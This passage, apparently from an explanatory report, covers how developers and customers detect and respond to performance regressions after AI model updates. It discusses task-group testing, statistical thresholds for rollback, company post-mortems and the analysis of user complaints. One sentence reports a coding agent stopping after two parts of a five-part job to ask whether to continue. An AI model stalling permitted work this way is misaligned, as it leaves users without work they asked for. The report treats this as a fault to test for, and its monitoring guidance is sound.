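A single new failure is weak evidence of degradation, and an overall score can hide changes in particular kinds of task, so it helps to look at groups of similar tasks. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) automates this by dividing the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified into 52 or 60 groups. Within each group, the agent worked in a similar way and either passed nearly all the tasks or failed nearly all of them. After an update, the program runs one to four tasks from each group and ranks the groups by how likely the agent is to have got worse at them.

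The ranking scored 8% to 49% higher than random order on a measure of how early it found the groups that had declined. When Muse and colleagues replaced Claude 4.5 Sonnet with Claude 4.5 Opus, the share of solved tasks rose from 71.4% to 76.8%, but 7 of the 52 groups got worse.

Some of those seven declines may be noise. Muse and colleagues count a group as worse if its failure rate rises at all, and many groups contain only five to ten tasks. If a group passed every task the first time, one unlucky run is enough to count it as worse, and it has no room to improve. The study also tested only software repair. A small company can get much of the benefit by reporting a separate score for each group of tasks in its own suite, such as those with long documents or resumed sessions, and rerunning any group whose score drops.

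Grouping can also reveal a fault too rare to show in any one task. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that hospitals monitor abilities that many tasks share, such as summarizing. In their example, a hospital uses one model to summarize hospital stays, draft notes from clinic visits and write discharge instructions. The model occasionally leaves out information in each task, but only the combined reports show that this happens when the input is too long.

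Combining results from several tasks can make a shared fault easier to detect. In a hypothetical example, staff check 400 documents from each of three tasks before and after an update, and omissions rise from 8 to 16 in each task. For one task, z is 1.6, which chance could easily explain. For all three together, omissions rise from 24 to 48 and z is 2.8. If the fault affected only one task, combining them would lower z because the two healthy tasks would dilute the change.

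Kellogg and colleagues present a proposal and do not report a trial. They expect very high-risk uses to need their own monitoring and human oversight as well. They also want hospitals to name the person responsible for finding the cause of a decline. Otherwise, several departments may receive an alarm without any of them acting on it.

### Deciding what to do

A developer and a customer have different options:

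| Who | Option | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Delay the release | Users wait for improvements |
| Developer | Release it to a few users first | Those users get any fault |
| Developer | Return to the previous version | Everyone loses the update's benefits |
| Customer | Stay on an older version | No new security fixes, and the provider may withdraw it |
| Customer | Change provider | Moving is expensive and needs a new baseline |
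| Customer | Have people check the work | Slow, so best kept for actions that are hard to undo |

Releasing an update gradually also produces better evidence. If a developer gives the new version to a random 5% of users, the other 95% serve as a comparison over the same days. Harder requests or busier servers then affect both groups alike.

An update can make a model better overall and still break something important to a customer. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studied six model updates on six benchmarks, looking for a warning sign, such as low confidence, that would identify the questions the old model answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. It found no single sign that worked across all the updates and benchmarks. A customer who wants to keep the old model for some tasks therefore has to test both versions on those tasks.

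How much evidence a decision needs depends on the cost of being wrong. Let F be the cost of acting on a false alarm and M the cost of ignoring a real decline that the action would have fixed. If p is the probability that the decline is real, acting is cheaper on average when:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose a month of undetected decline would cost a company $18,000. If nothing was wrong, going back to last month's release would cost $2,000, and changing provider would cost $42,000. The company should therefore go back to the earlier release once p, the probability that the model has declined, exceeds 10%, but change provider only once p exceeds 70%.

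To estimate p, suppose that a decline begins in 2% of weeks, and that the weekly test detects 80% of declines and gives a false alarm in 2.5% of healthy weeks. In 1,000 weeks, the company would get 16 real alarms and about 25 false ones, so p is about 40% after one alarm. That is enough to go back to the old release immediately but not to change provider. If a fresh run of the same test also shows a drop, p rises to about 95%.

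The 2% is a guess, and the answer depends on it. The calculation still supports taking easy, reversible steps immediately and investigating before more demanding ones, as a general rule. Anthropic did this in September 2025, when it could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there.

People can also lose the ability to work without a model. Kellogg and colleagues warn that health workers who rely on a model may lose skills, which makes it harder to switch the model off when it gets worse. They suggest that staff regularly practise important tasks without AI. This keeps F low in the formula.

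### What the companies promised and what they did

After the faults of 2025, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality tests on its production systems, and better tools for investigating complaints without compromising privacy. It had already added a check for unexpected characters before each release.

Anthropic's response to faults in Claude Code's harness the following spring showed mixed progress. The company says it could immediately confirm that its API and the servers behind it were unaffected, as continuous production tests should allow. But its evaluations did not at first reproduce the faults. It then promised to test every system prompt change on each model separately and to have more employees use the exact public version. For changes that might make the model less capable, it promised gradual releases and soak periods, in which a change runs for a while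 before wider release.

There is some evidence that Anthropic followed through. In July 2026, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that a designated owner has to approve every change to the system prompt and that different models now get different prompts. The team was also turning users' complaints into new evaluations, such as one for the agent stopping after two parts of a five-part job to ask whether to continue. When a code change causes an incident, the team adds that change to a test set for its automated code reviewer.

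When asked whether the team could be sure that a prompt change was an improvement, Wu replied, "We don't have complete confidence". Wu also said that new features go first to employees and some early customers. This is a form of gradual release, but it means that some employees still use a different version from the public. The interview gives no figures on how many declines the team's methods catch.

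OpenAI kept its promise to trace feedback by releasing the new reporting tool the day after it announced the investigation. It also moved all its employees to the same setup as outside users. It had also promised a permanent team to monitor how Codex performs in real use. Sottiaux's explanation of the deleted files shows that OpenAI was still investigating reports nine months later, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI had created the team.

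Customers can adopt some of these practices themselves. In a course for developers, Anthropic advises running a set of evaluations whenever a model or prompt changes and adding new cases from monitoring as the old ones become too easy.

### Why user reports remain necessary

Users try combinations of tasks, tools and settings that no tester has thought of, on a scale that no benchmark can match. Anthropic says it was able to find and fix the faults of 2026 because people sent feedback or posted reproducible examples.

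The number of complaints is a poor measure of quality, because a popular post can double it overnight. The share that comes from each group of servers is more informative, because publicity might increase complaints from every group but shouldn't change their shares. Suppose one group handles 5% of a provider's traffic but accounts for 18 of the day's 100 complaints. Without a fault, the provider would expect about five, and chance would almost never produce 18. The provider still has to check that the group doesn't serve unusual customers, such as those with the longest sessions.

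The same comparison works for harness versions, times of day and reasoning settings if each report includes them. A customer who notices a problem can help by sending the conversation, the version number, the time and an earlier example of the same task done well.
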